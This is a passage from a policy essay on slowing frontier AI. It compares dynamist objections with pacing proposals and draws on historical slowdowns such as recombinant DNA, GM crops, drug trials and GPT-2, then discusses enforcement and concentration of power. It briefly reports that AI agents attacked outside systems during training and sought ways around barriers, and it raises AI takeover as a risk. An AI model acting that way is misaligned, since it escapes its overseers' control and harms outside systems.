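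Wildavsky and Deutsch both allow exceptions, and much of the case for slowing AI depends on them. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He thought anticipation was better when people can predict a danger with confidence and know what to do about it. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes anticipation as also necessary when the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then have to foresee the difficulties they could not recover from.

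Wildavsky's condition about prediction favours preventing break-ins like those of 2026, because we now know that agents may attack outside systems during training and that taking the training environment offline stops them. His two conditions conflict in the case of a superintelligence that escapes human control. Nobody can predict in detail how that would happen or what would prevent it, which is a reason to rely on resilience, but there might be nobody left to recover, which is a reason to anticipate the danger. Dynamists tend to stress the unpredictability, while people who want a slowdown tend to stress that the loss could be permanent, so both can cite Wildavsky.

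Deutsch makes a narrower exception, for innovations that destroy the growth of knowledge itself. He argues that the harm from any other innovation is finite, while the good can be unlimited. He is sceptical of claims that such a catastrophe is near, because pessimists have made them throughout history. That record is a good reason to demand evidence for these claims, but it can't show that they will always be wrong, since a civilisation that had suffered such a catastrophe would no longer be keeping records.

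How much knowledge a slowdown would prevent also depends on which trials it stops. At the frontier, a handful of companies build fairly similar models, while nurses, teachers, programmers and small firms try out existing models in thousands of different ways. A compute cap would slow the companies' trials and leave the users' more varied ones alone. Dynamists answer that users can't discover what a model is good for, or what it does badly, if nobody has trained it. In the summer of 2026, people did learn something from OpenAI's agents that no study of weaker models had made so clear.

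### Limits that outlast their reasons

In 1966 the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York and refused to take the state's licensing test, which required finger waving and reverse pincurling, techniques he said nobody had used since the days of silent films. He eventually forced the regulators to promise to change the test. Postrel uses the story to show that regulators lack a hairdresser's knowledge, but it also shows that a rule can go on protecting an old way of working long after customers have stopped wanting it. Three decades later, a California hairstylist who only braided hair was suing the state over a licence that focused on chemical treatments.

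Dynamists expect the same of limits on AI. If a regulator lifts a limit too early and something goes wrong, everyone can see who was responsible. Keeping a limit too long harms patients whose treatments are never invented and people whose firms are never founded, and most of them will never know. Bostrom says a pause could backfire in this way if a short moratorium became a permanent ban, or if officials kept extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He also mentions the opposite danger, that a pause that comes too early will look pointless and make people unwilling to pause when it would help.

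Companies may also come to profit from a limit, which would give them a motive to defend it after the danger has passed. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) thinks that the leading labs may be sincere about pacing, but that it would also be strategically useful to them. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and its training delay, according to a report that Parekh cites. One day's share price proves little, but it suggests that investors did not expect pacing to hurt the company.

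So far, voluntary limits on frontier AI have tended to end early. OpenAI's halts were short, and Anthropic has already loosened its safety policy once. Competition puts constant pressure on any company that holds itself back. A law would be harder to drop, which appeals to people who want a slowdown but strikes dynamists as dangerous.

An expiry date is the usual remedy. If a limit ends after a year unless the legislature renews it, its supporters have to make the case again with fresh evidence. This would work better for a waiting period than for a pause, because companies still finish new models during a waiting period and evaluators can report what they found in them. A year-long pause would produce no such reports, so the legislature would have to decide on much the same arguments as before. Legislators can also fall into the habit of renewing a measure because nobody wants the blame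 for what might follow if it ended, a weakness Wildavsky would have recognised.

### Could an adjustable limit satisfy Postrel's rules?

Pacing, as Leicht describes it, conflicts with the kind of rules Postrel favors. The Daily Economy's *Embrace Dynamism* quotes her as wanting universal rules to be "broadly applicable and rarely changed", and a limit that moves with the evidence changes often. Pacing still sounds more open than a ban, because it can mean speeding up as well as slowing down.

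Variable speed limits on motorways show that a rule can be both stable and adjustable. The posted limit drops in fog and rises when the fog clears, while the law that drivers must obey it stays the same for decades. Drivers can plan a journey because they know roughly what lowers the limit. A speed limit for AI could work like this if a law fixed in advance which findings lengthen the wait and which shorten it. Amodei's version leaves extensions to an agency's judgement. Postrel objects to this combination of specific rules and broad discretion because nobody can depend on it.

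The table compares a wait that an agency can extend at its discretion with one that follows a published formula and expires unless the legislature renews it.

| Postrel's rule | Wait at an agency's discretion | Wait with a formula and an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Let people act on their own knowledge | Fails, because a developer with good reason to think its model safe still has to wait | Fails in the same way, but for a known time |
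| Apply to generic units | Mostly passes, if every frontier model gets the same wait whatever its purpose | Mostly passes |
| Allow lasting commitments | Fails, because companies can't plan around it | Passes |
| Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Partly passes: critics can speak, but no rival can show that a shorter wait is safe | Does better, because each renewal brings a public argument |
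| Leave room for narrower rules | Partly passes: companies can wait longer but not less | Partly passes |

No legal limit can fully satisfy the rule that people should be free to act on their own knowledge. A company that learns something alarming about its model can slow down, but one that learns something reassuring can't exceed the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo count this as an advantage of their cap because they assume companies are the more eager party. A dynamist who doubts this assumption will see only that companies can't act on reassuring knowledge.

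Postrel does admire one limit. In the 1970s, overfishing at Alanya in Turkey was leading to violence. After more than a decade of experiments, members of the local fishing cooperative settled on a system that gives each boat turns at each fishing spot and keeps the boats far enough apart. National law allowed cooperatives to make such arrangements, but the fishers themselves designed the rules they had to obey. The fishers whose turn it was would find anyone who had taken their spot.

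An agreement among AI companies to wait before using new models would resemble the fishers' rules more than a federal agency would, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is already a narrower rule of the kind Postrel allows. The comparison fails in two ways. Fishers can see each other cheating, but one AI company can't see what another is training, so the agreement would need auditors. The fishers also lost the fish if their rules failed, while much of the harm from a weak agreement among AI companies would fall on people who had no say in it, such as the staff of Hugging Face.

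Postrel's rule about feedback therefore applies to developers as well as regulators. She says that nobody should have the privilege of experimenting "insulated from the effects of failure". A company that can damage outsiders without paying for it has some of that privilege. Dynamists usually propose legal liability as the remedy, because it makes the company pay but lets it choose its own pace. Liability works for harms up to the value of the company. Amodei has warned of damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which would bankrupt most firms, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

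## What happened when other technologies were slowed or introduced in stages?

Supporters of pacing expect people to use the extra time well, while dynamists expect limits to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Earlier slowdowns provide some evidence on both claims. In each case, it matters what people slowed, what they learned in that time, whether they relaxed the limit as evidence came in, and what they lost by waiting.

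### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice a gene from one species into another, usually the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene each time it divided. They called the result recombinant DNA. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biologist Robert Pollack worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers. Paul Berg, whose work had prompted the worry, held off because he couldn't be sure his staff were safe.

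In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria a resistance that their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists objected, but all of them complied.

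The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, over the protests of some well-known participants, that the work should resume under strict rules. The pause had given them time to argue and organise, but they had few data to go on. Most of the evidence came later, from experiments done under the rules.

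The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most recombinant DNA research, issued its guidelines for the work in June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks and showers. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. At the second of three levels of weakening, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. *Trust in Science* explains that researchers had to use the technology to find out whether it was dangerous. Containment let them do so while limiting the damage from any mistake.

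The evidence on the risks of recombinant DNA was mostly reassuring. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that experts at a June 1977 workshop agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injecting a thousandth of a microgram of polyoma DNA could infect a mouse, but mice that ate micrograms of it stayed healthy. Some scientists found the wider set of virus experiments less reassuring and argued against relaxing the rules.

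NIH was slow to relax its recombinant DNA guidelines at first. Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection. But NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting out a procedure for making them, and the rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. In May 1977 opponents sued to block the government's own study of the risks, which could show whether the rules were necessary. A court did not reject the suit until March 1978.

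The December 1978 revision of the NIH rules on recombinant DNA lowered the containment levels, exempted the safest experiments and added the missing procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting of its advisory committee, which heard comments and voted in public. Talbot reports that NIH then revised the rules about every three months. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and high school students were doing some of them.

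The rules probably set the field back by two or three years at most. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, describes how they hampered his team. The team spent a month in a laboratory with the highest level of containment, at Britain's germ warfare establishment, trying to make human insulin in bacteria, and failed. A rival team, which built the gene chemically and so avoided the strictest rules, succeeded in 1978. Berg and Singer add that useful products took longer than expected partly because the experiments were harder than anyone had thought.

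Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a smaller slowdown of its own in 1976, when the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt the more hazardous recombinant DNA experiments for six months while a review board studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of its members had known anything about the subject. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed. Having a fixed period and a specific question allowed laypeople to make a public decision about a technical subject.

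Nobody has traced any public health harm to recombinant DNA, so the limits aren't known to have prevented any accident. Berg said in a 1977 interview, quoted in Distillations, that halting the work had been right at the time but that he didn't know whether he would do it again. Fredrickson thought the same uncertainty should lead to the same initial caution in future, even though the overreaction that followed had seriously obstructed research.

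### Genetically modified crops in Europe

By 1995 Berg and Singer were complaining that regulators still treated genetically engineered plants more strictly than conventionally bred ones, whose genetic changes are less well understood. The European Union (EU) went much further. After approving a few modified crops, including an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, it approved no more between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food supply, though no law imposed the halt. The outbreak of mad cow disease had recently damaged public trust in official assurances about food.

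Britain used the time to run an unusually good experiment. From 1999, researchers had farmers sow half of a field with a crop genetically modified to tolerate a particular weedkiller and the other half with a conventional variety, in about 60 fields for each type of crop. They published the first results in October 2003. The modified beet and spring oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds, and therefore less food for insects and birds, while the modified maize left more. These differences came from the weedkillers that farmers used with each variety. The maize result was partly due to farmers using atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban, on the conventional maize. This was piecemeal reform much as Popper described it, with a definite question for each crop and a built-in comparison. In March 2004 the government accepted the modified maize in principle, but the manufacturer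 withdrew it within weeks because it thought the government's conditions made the crop unprofitable.

The EU met the five governments' condition in 2003 by adopting labelling and tracing rules, and the formal halt ended soon after, when the EU approved a modified sweetcorn for import in 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had operated a general moratorium and caused undue delay. The panel did not judge whether the crops were safe.

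The blockage on growing modified crops lasted, unlike the one on importing them. A company that applied in 2001 to sell another insect-resistant maize was still waiting in 2013, when an EU court ruled that the European Commission had failed to act on the application. European farmers, most of them in Spain, still grew only one modified crop commercially, MON 810. In 2010 the Commission reviewed more than 130 EU-funded research projects spanning 25 years and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. Five years later the EU made it easier for its members to ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and more than half did.

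Evidence about safety did little to loosen the EU's limits on genetically modified crops because many opponents had other reasons for supporting them. They disliked the power of seed companies, wanted to protect organic farms or preferred another kind of farming. An open society is free to turn down a safe product, and the 2015 rules let each country make its own choice and change it later. But governments that refused the crops could learn little about how they would do in their own fields. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three-quarters in the years after 1998. In December 2025, more than a quarter of a century after the halt began, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many plants made by newer gene-editing methods from most of the rules.

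Economists at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers were forgoing between €443 million and €929 million a year by not growing genetically modified crops. The estimate depends on how many farmers would have adopted them. Countries outside Europe were also affected. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid, partly because its government feared losing European customers for its crops.

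### Staged drug trials

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. An American company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe limb defects in newborn babies. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States, where the company had handed out samples.

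Kelsey's delay in approving thalidomide yielded useful information because other countries were using the drug in the meantime. Americans learned of its dangers from the terrible harm it did in Europe. If every country had waited, the evidence would have had to come from somewhere else, such as tests on pregnant animals, which the manufacturer had not carried out properly.

Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to show in well-controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as showing that it was safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. In the terms of the AI proposals, the United States replaced a waiting period with a safety gate. Today, companies test drugs in stages. The first trial checks safety and dosage, usually in fewer than 100 people. The second looks for signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing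 treatment in hundreds or thousands. A company can stop after any stage, and most candidate drugs fail at one of them.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law harmed consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on everything they spent on medicines. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole decline to the law. He also found little sign that it had kept many useless drugs off the market.

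Later work weakened part of this conclusion. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the cost of discovering a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The comparison suggests that American regulation roughly doubled the cost, and that something affecting both countries caused the rest of the increase.

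Peltzman's count also gives useless drugs the same weight as useful ones. The 1962 law required the FDA to review drugs already on sale, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for decades, but it took deliberate trials to show that they didn't work, because patients often get better anyway and a single doctor can't tell why.

Relaxing the system took about 30 years. In the late 1980s AIDS patients protested that they would die waiting for approvals, and in 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs on early evidence. That year Congress also let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs. Amodei says testing and approval still typically take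 seven to eight years. He wants regulators to shorten this as AI improves drug research, although he proposes mandatory testing for AI models, like that for aircraft.

A ban on trials had a worse record than the staged system. The FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide (Grace, 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*). Nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved, since none had been licensed by 2025. But the ban prevented trials that could have shown whether newer vaccines were safe.

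### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The model could continue a piece of writing fairly convincingly, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February, the company published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and held back the full version with 1.5 billion. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

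OpenAI learned some useful things by releasing GPT-2 in stages. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the version released in May 2019, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model, so the last step added little risk on that measure. OpenAI also found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions, and it built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output.

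The evidence about misuse was weaker than it looked. Few people in 2019 had the skill to run GPT-2, and its text drifted off topic after a few paragraphs. Cheap AI spam became common only after chatbots arrived in late 2022. The trial could show whether people would misuse GPT-2, but it gave little evidence of what they would do with a better model that was easier to use.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model did little harm, because the company continued its own research and outsiders had smaller versions to study. It also did little to restrain others, since it could limit access only until someone else repeated the work. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

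### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so, and Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, founded an AI company that year. Because no pause took place, we can't tell from this case what one would have taught anyone. The case does show how little a request achieves when no company has a particular fault to fix.

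*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) examines why early signatories of the letter calling for a pause in AI development signed it. The researchers emailed 143 signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted to alert regulators and the public, and some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious despite competition. The sample is small and includes only people who agreed to take part, but it suggests that supporters saw the letter more as a warning than as a policy proposal.

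One of them, Benjamin Rosman, made an argument close to Popper's. He said software developers usually release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI, people might someday have only one chance to get something right. Another, Phillip Isola, described the opposing view as the pragmatic belief that people need a first catastrophe before they can regulate, because the consequences are hard to foresee.

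By 2026 even some supporters of limits on AI, including Koh, Sanguanmoo and Amodei, thought the letter had come too early. Amodei argued that nobody could have used the extra time well while models were so weak. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) is more dismissive, pointing out that humans are still around and that American unemployment was only 4.3%. It objects to the idea of a pause as well as its timing.

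These verdicts rely on knowing how the next three years turned out, which the signatories did not. The Asilomar scientists also slowed down over a danger that never materialised, and many people still praise them for it. Amodei's objection is better because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Berg's group could say they wanted the time for a conference, methods of containment and tests on particular organisms. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to write shared safety protocols during the pause, but nobody then had a reliable test of whether such protocols worked.

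The six-month pause might still have helped governments narrow their gap with the technology by six months, if it had delayed every later model by that long and lawmakers had kept working at the same speed. But lawmakers were mostly reacting to what the models did, so they would probably have waited for the same evidence and received it six months later.

### Halts and restricted releases in 2026

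The AI slowdowns of 2026 had more definite purposes. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI's first halt lasted two weeks and brought more security controls. OpenAI evidently did not learn enough from it to prevent the incident that led to the second halt.

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company said that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not be offered to the general public. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by model size, whereas Anthropic chose the first users by whether they could repair the flaws the model found.

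The partners learned of thousands of flaws, many of which had survived years of human review. Governments also learned from the test. Amodei writes that Mythos Preview proved that AI models are now tools of "global and national strategic consequence", and he cites it as the main reason for moving from disclosure rules to binding ones. A test with a few dozen trusted users was enough to show this, because the model's strategic importance depended on what it could do and hardly at all on how many people had it.

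Using the time well was harder, and most of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model, because people have to check each report, write a fix and get users to install it. The restriction also put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, since they ran the same vulnerable software without access to the tool. Anthropic said it would develop safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering anything as capable to everyone. This is sensible, but the company alone decides when the safeguards are good enough. The restriction does not stop a rival from training a similar model, as the two graduates did with GPT-2.

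### What separated learning from blockage

The table compares the cases in which someone imposed a limit on a technology. It leaves out the 2023 letter, which did not slow anything, and OpenAI's halts, which were pauses to repair its own systems.

| Case | Did small-scale trials continue? | Who could get the limit loosened? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, in containment | At first nobody had a clear route; from 1978 anyone could propose a change | Two and a half frozen years, then steady relaxation |
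| Modified crops in Europe | Yes, but far fewer | A majority of governments large enough to outvote the rest | Some learning, then lasting blockage of cultivation |
| Drug trials | Yes, in stages | A company, for its own drug, by presenting results | Much learning about drugs, slow change to the rules |
| Strep A vaccines | No, not in people | The FDA | About 30 years without human trials |
| GPT-2 | Yes, with smaller models | OpenAI | Some learning, full release in nine months |
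| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, with selected users | Anthropic | Rapid learning about flaws, slower repairs |

People learned about the risks when small trials continued and tested for the danger they feared. Biologists tested whether their bacteria could cause disease, and British researchers counted weeds. The 1974 moratorium stopped some trials, but it was short and led to a system that allowed them again. The ban on strep A trials stopped the research that could have shown whether the ban was still necessary.

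Restrictions eased where a procedure required someone to respond. After 1978, a biologist who thought a rule was too strict could get a public vote on it within months. A drug company that presents trial results can expect a decision, even if it is slow. But the company that wanted to sell its maize in Europe presented its evidence and spent 12 years without an answer. Agreement about the aim also mattered. Almost everyone wanted recombinant DNA research to go ahead if it was safe, but many Europeans did not want modified crops even if they were safe, so no safety study could settle the dispute.

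If these patterns hold for AI, they are another reason to prefer a waiting period to a general pause. An agency that can extend the wait should have to explain each extension by a deadline. Otherwise a developer could be left waiting for permission, as the maize company was, without a refusal it could challenge.

### How far these cases can be trusted

These six cases can't establish a general rule, because whoever chose them already knew how they ended. People remember slowdowns that caused controversy or became models, and forget the many delays that helped or harmed without anyone noticing. Advocates on each side then choose from the cases people remember. To show that restraint is possible, Grace lists technologies that people slowed, so the list omits failed attempts. A dynamist who starts with Peltzman and European maize will get a different impression of the same history.

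It is also easy to find a pattern by chance. Suppose five slowdowns each ended in either learning or blockage, and a feature with no influence on the outcome had a 50% chance of being present in each. There would still be a 1 in 16 chance that the feature was present in every case that ended one way and absent from every case that ended the other. Someone who looked at ten such features would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one that matched the outcomes perfectly. The two features that stand out in the table are worth taking seriously because they have plausible mechanisms, but the table alone would be poor evidence for either.

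Few of the cases show what would have happened without the limit. Drug regulation comes closest because economists could compare many drugs across several countries, but they still disagreed about how much of the decline the law had caused. Nobody can know whether, without Asilomar, public fear would have led to harsher limits, as Berg and Singer believe it might have, or the science would have moved faster.

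The cases also differ from frontier AI in ways that affect the lesson. NIH could withhold money from biologists who broke its rules, whereas the largest AI companies pay for their own research. A bacterium that escapes from a laboratory doesn't look for ways around the next barrier, as OpenAI's agents did. In every case here, people were still able to learn after a mistake, even after the thalidomide disaster. We can therefore learn more from this history about how to run a limit than about whether a danger that could end all further learning justifies one.

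## Who would set the pace, and would that concentrate power?

Biologists obeyed the recombinant DNA rules partly because NIH could withhold their grants. A limit on frontier AI would need something comparable, with an authority to set it, inspectors to check compliance, and penalties for companies that break it. Many critics worry more about this system of control than about the delay, because whoever ran it would have great influence over a technology that much of the economy uses.

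### What enforcement would take

Each kind of limit would require different powers, and people could abuse them in different ways.

| Limit | What inspectors would have to see | How the people in charge could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute for research | Records of every job on a company's chips, and the location of all its data centres | Pass on a company's research plans, or count a favoured firm's research as customer service |
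| Safety gate | The model, its test results and how staff use it before release | Refuse a model because they dislike its owner or its answers |
| Speed limit | When each model finished training, and what staff have used it for since | Extend one company's wait but not its rival's |
| Agreement among companies | One another's training, through an auditor they all trust | Shut out newcomers in the name of safety |
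| General pause | Every data centre that could train a frontier model | Keep the pause going, or exempt the government's own projects |
| Worldwide cut in compute | Industrial AI chips in every country | Bring much of the economy to a stop by withholding a signature |

A staged release needs none of this while it remains voluntary, but then nobody outside the company can insist on it.

The better the inspectors are, the smaller the penalties can be. A company that thinks only about money will comply when

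fine > gain from cheating ÷ chance that inspectors notice

Suppose that skipping a 90-day wait is worth $2 billion to a company. If inspectors would catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $8 billion to deter it. If evaluators inside the company would catch four in five, anything over $2.5 billion is enough. People who dislike intrusive inspection therefore have to accept either very harsh penalties or a limit that companies will often break.

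Companies could try to do without a public authority by making a pact, but American antitrust law forbids many agreements in which competitors restrict what they offer, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors can't justify a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that promised one another to wait 90 days might have to make much the same argument. Congress could exempt them, but it would probably want an agency to supervise the agreement, which would put the companies under a public authority again.

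### Plans that put someone in charge

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in May 2025 that some of AI safety advocates' favourite policies are stasist in Postrel's sense, because they rely on someone at the centre to keep the future under control. She thinks critics miss this problem when they call the advocates anti-technology. Most of the advocates she knows, she says, love technology and happily take risks.

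Toner's most extreme example is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation by default. Bostrom concluded that a general defence against such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Toner replies that if purely black balls exist, we are probably doomed anyway. She expects many more dark grey balls, whose danger depends on how societies handle them, and thinks treating them all as black would be a mistake.

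She finds a milder form of the same attitude in the common assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. Fewer projects could coordinate more easily and would be easier for a government to watch. But with a single project, there would be no other project to compare it with, and its critics would have nowhere else to go. She has similar doubts about non-proliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands, and about the push in 2023 to license the training of frontier models. That August she helped run two workshops on how licensing might work, which concluded that it was not feasible at the time.

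Toner also looks for AI policies that fit Postrel's rules for an open-ended society. Requiring companies to be open about their work and protecting whistleblowers both give people knowledge they can act on and make criticism easier. Independent auditors help companies make promises that others can believe. Openly available models let many more people experiment, although Toner would add some friction before anyone published a frontier model. None of these policies slows AI progress, but they provide most of the information that a speed limit would need, so a government could adopt them first and decide about the limit later.

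One critic who admired Toner's essay replied that Postrel's dynamism depends on a stable background. People cooperate and keep their commitments when they expect the rules to last long enough for cooperation to benefit them. Most inventions, such as container shipping, change the rules in ways people can learn to handle. A few change so many rules so quickly that people no longer know which ones apply, and voluntary arrangements break down. The critic would therefore remove barriers to building houses and power stations but be much more careful with AI.

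This is a good reason to treat AI differently from housing, but it doesn't show that a central authority would understand the new situation better than everyone else. It also applies only if AI is one of the exceptional inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. If they are right, a society that built an authority to set the pace would have taken on the dangers of that power for very little benefit.

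### Would the leading companies gain?

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who writes about the politics of technology, says he wants AI to slow down but doesn't want Amodei or other company leaders to decide how. He points out that Amodei's fears were not strong enough to make him delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

Karpf mainly objects to comparing METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Bank supervisors get results because a government can punish a bank that ignores them. Without penalties, he thinks, METR's role looks more like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He would make AI companies legally liable when their products hack someone's website and enforce the law strictly, and he expects the companies would then slow themselves down.

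His suspicion that Anthropic's preferred rules favour Anthropic is a version of an old worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to control it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to a drug approval process designed by brand-name companies and so expensive that no generic could get through it. It argues that a power to block models that fail safety tests would similarly work against open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's products.

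Fixed costs are one way a slowdown could concentrate power. If evaluators, auditors and safety cases cost each company $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, while one with $300 million would spend a third. An exemption for small companies helps until one of them reaches the frontier and has to pay the full cost at once.

The details of a limit matter at least as much as its cost:

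- A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leader and lets its rivals catch up. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is of this kind.
- A cap on the share of compute that goes to research leaves the ranking alone. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times as many for research.
- A rule that 70% of compute must go to customers, as Lifland and colleagues proposed, would be almost impossible for a new company that doesn't have any customers yet.
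- A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models removes the free competition, whatever its effect on safety.

So the capture charge is fairly strong against some proposals and weak against others. It is also an argument about motives, and a company can have a selfish reason to support a good rule. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, more moderately recommends that policymakers consider Amodei's views with "healthy skepticism" because he has so much money at stake. By June 2026 Anthropic was approaching a $1 trillion valuation, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building God*.

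Whether or not it intended to, the US government has already given leading companies an advantage without slowing anyone. In June, President Trump ordered officials to finish a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, and they met the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House meeting that week. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. The administration then decided not to publish the document, according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Smaller labs complained, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

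### Power without a limit

Leaving AI companies alone also gives some people a great deal of power over others. A handful of companies already control the frontier, and recursive self-improvement could widen the leader's advantage. If one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and AI makes research four times as fast at both, that lead becomes equivalent to a year's progress at the old pace. The leader could then have capabilities that no rival, court or legislature was ready to deal with, and its chief executive would be harder to remove than a prime minister. Making the leader wait before using each new model for research would reduce that advantage.

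Toner thinks people who love dynamism should fear this outcome as well. She adds human agency to Postrel's idea of dynamism, so a busy economy in which AI systems or a few corporations make all the decisions wouldn't count as dynamic. Open-ended experiment would end if AI took over, or if a small group of people used AI to seize power and keep it. But she also says a society hasn't succeeded if it prevents those disasters by concentrating power enormously.

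The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says a race with China adds to the problem. Once people see AI as an arms race, restraining the companies looks unpatriotic, like obstructing the Apollo programme. Governments then protect national champions, although the institute argues that earlier national monopolies did not necessarily make their countries more competitive. These companies can end up protected by the government but free from public control. Whether a slowdown would hand the lead to a rival state is a separate question.

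A dynamist could answer that competition will eventually bring down even a powerful company, as it often has, whereas a government agency has no competitors. This is a fair point about ordinary companies, but it is weaker if the leading company's main product speeds up the company's own research, because rivals usually overtake a leader by learning faster than it does.

Governments can also act abruptly without a pacing law, as Leicht has warned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, says this has already begun, citing the blocking of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He calls the block "terrible" and ad hoc, and thinks it permanently damaged America's relations with its allies and its reputation as a reliable technology supplier. He would prefer a formal power to block models, with companies able to challenge decisions quickly in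 court.

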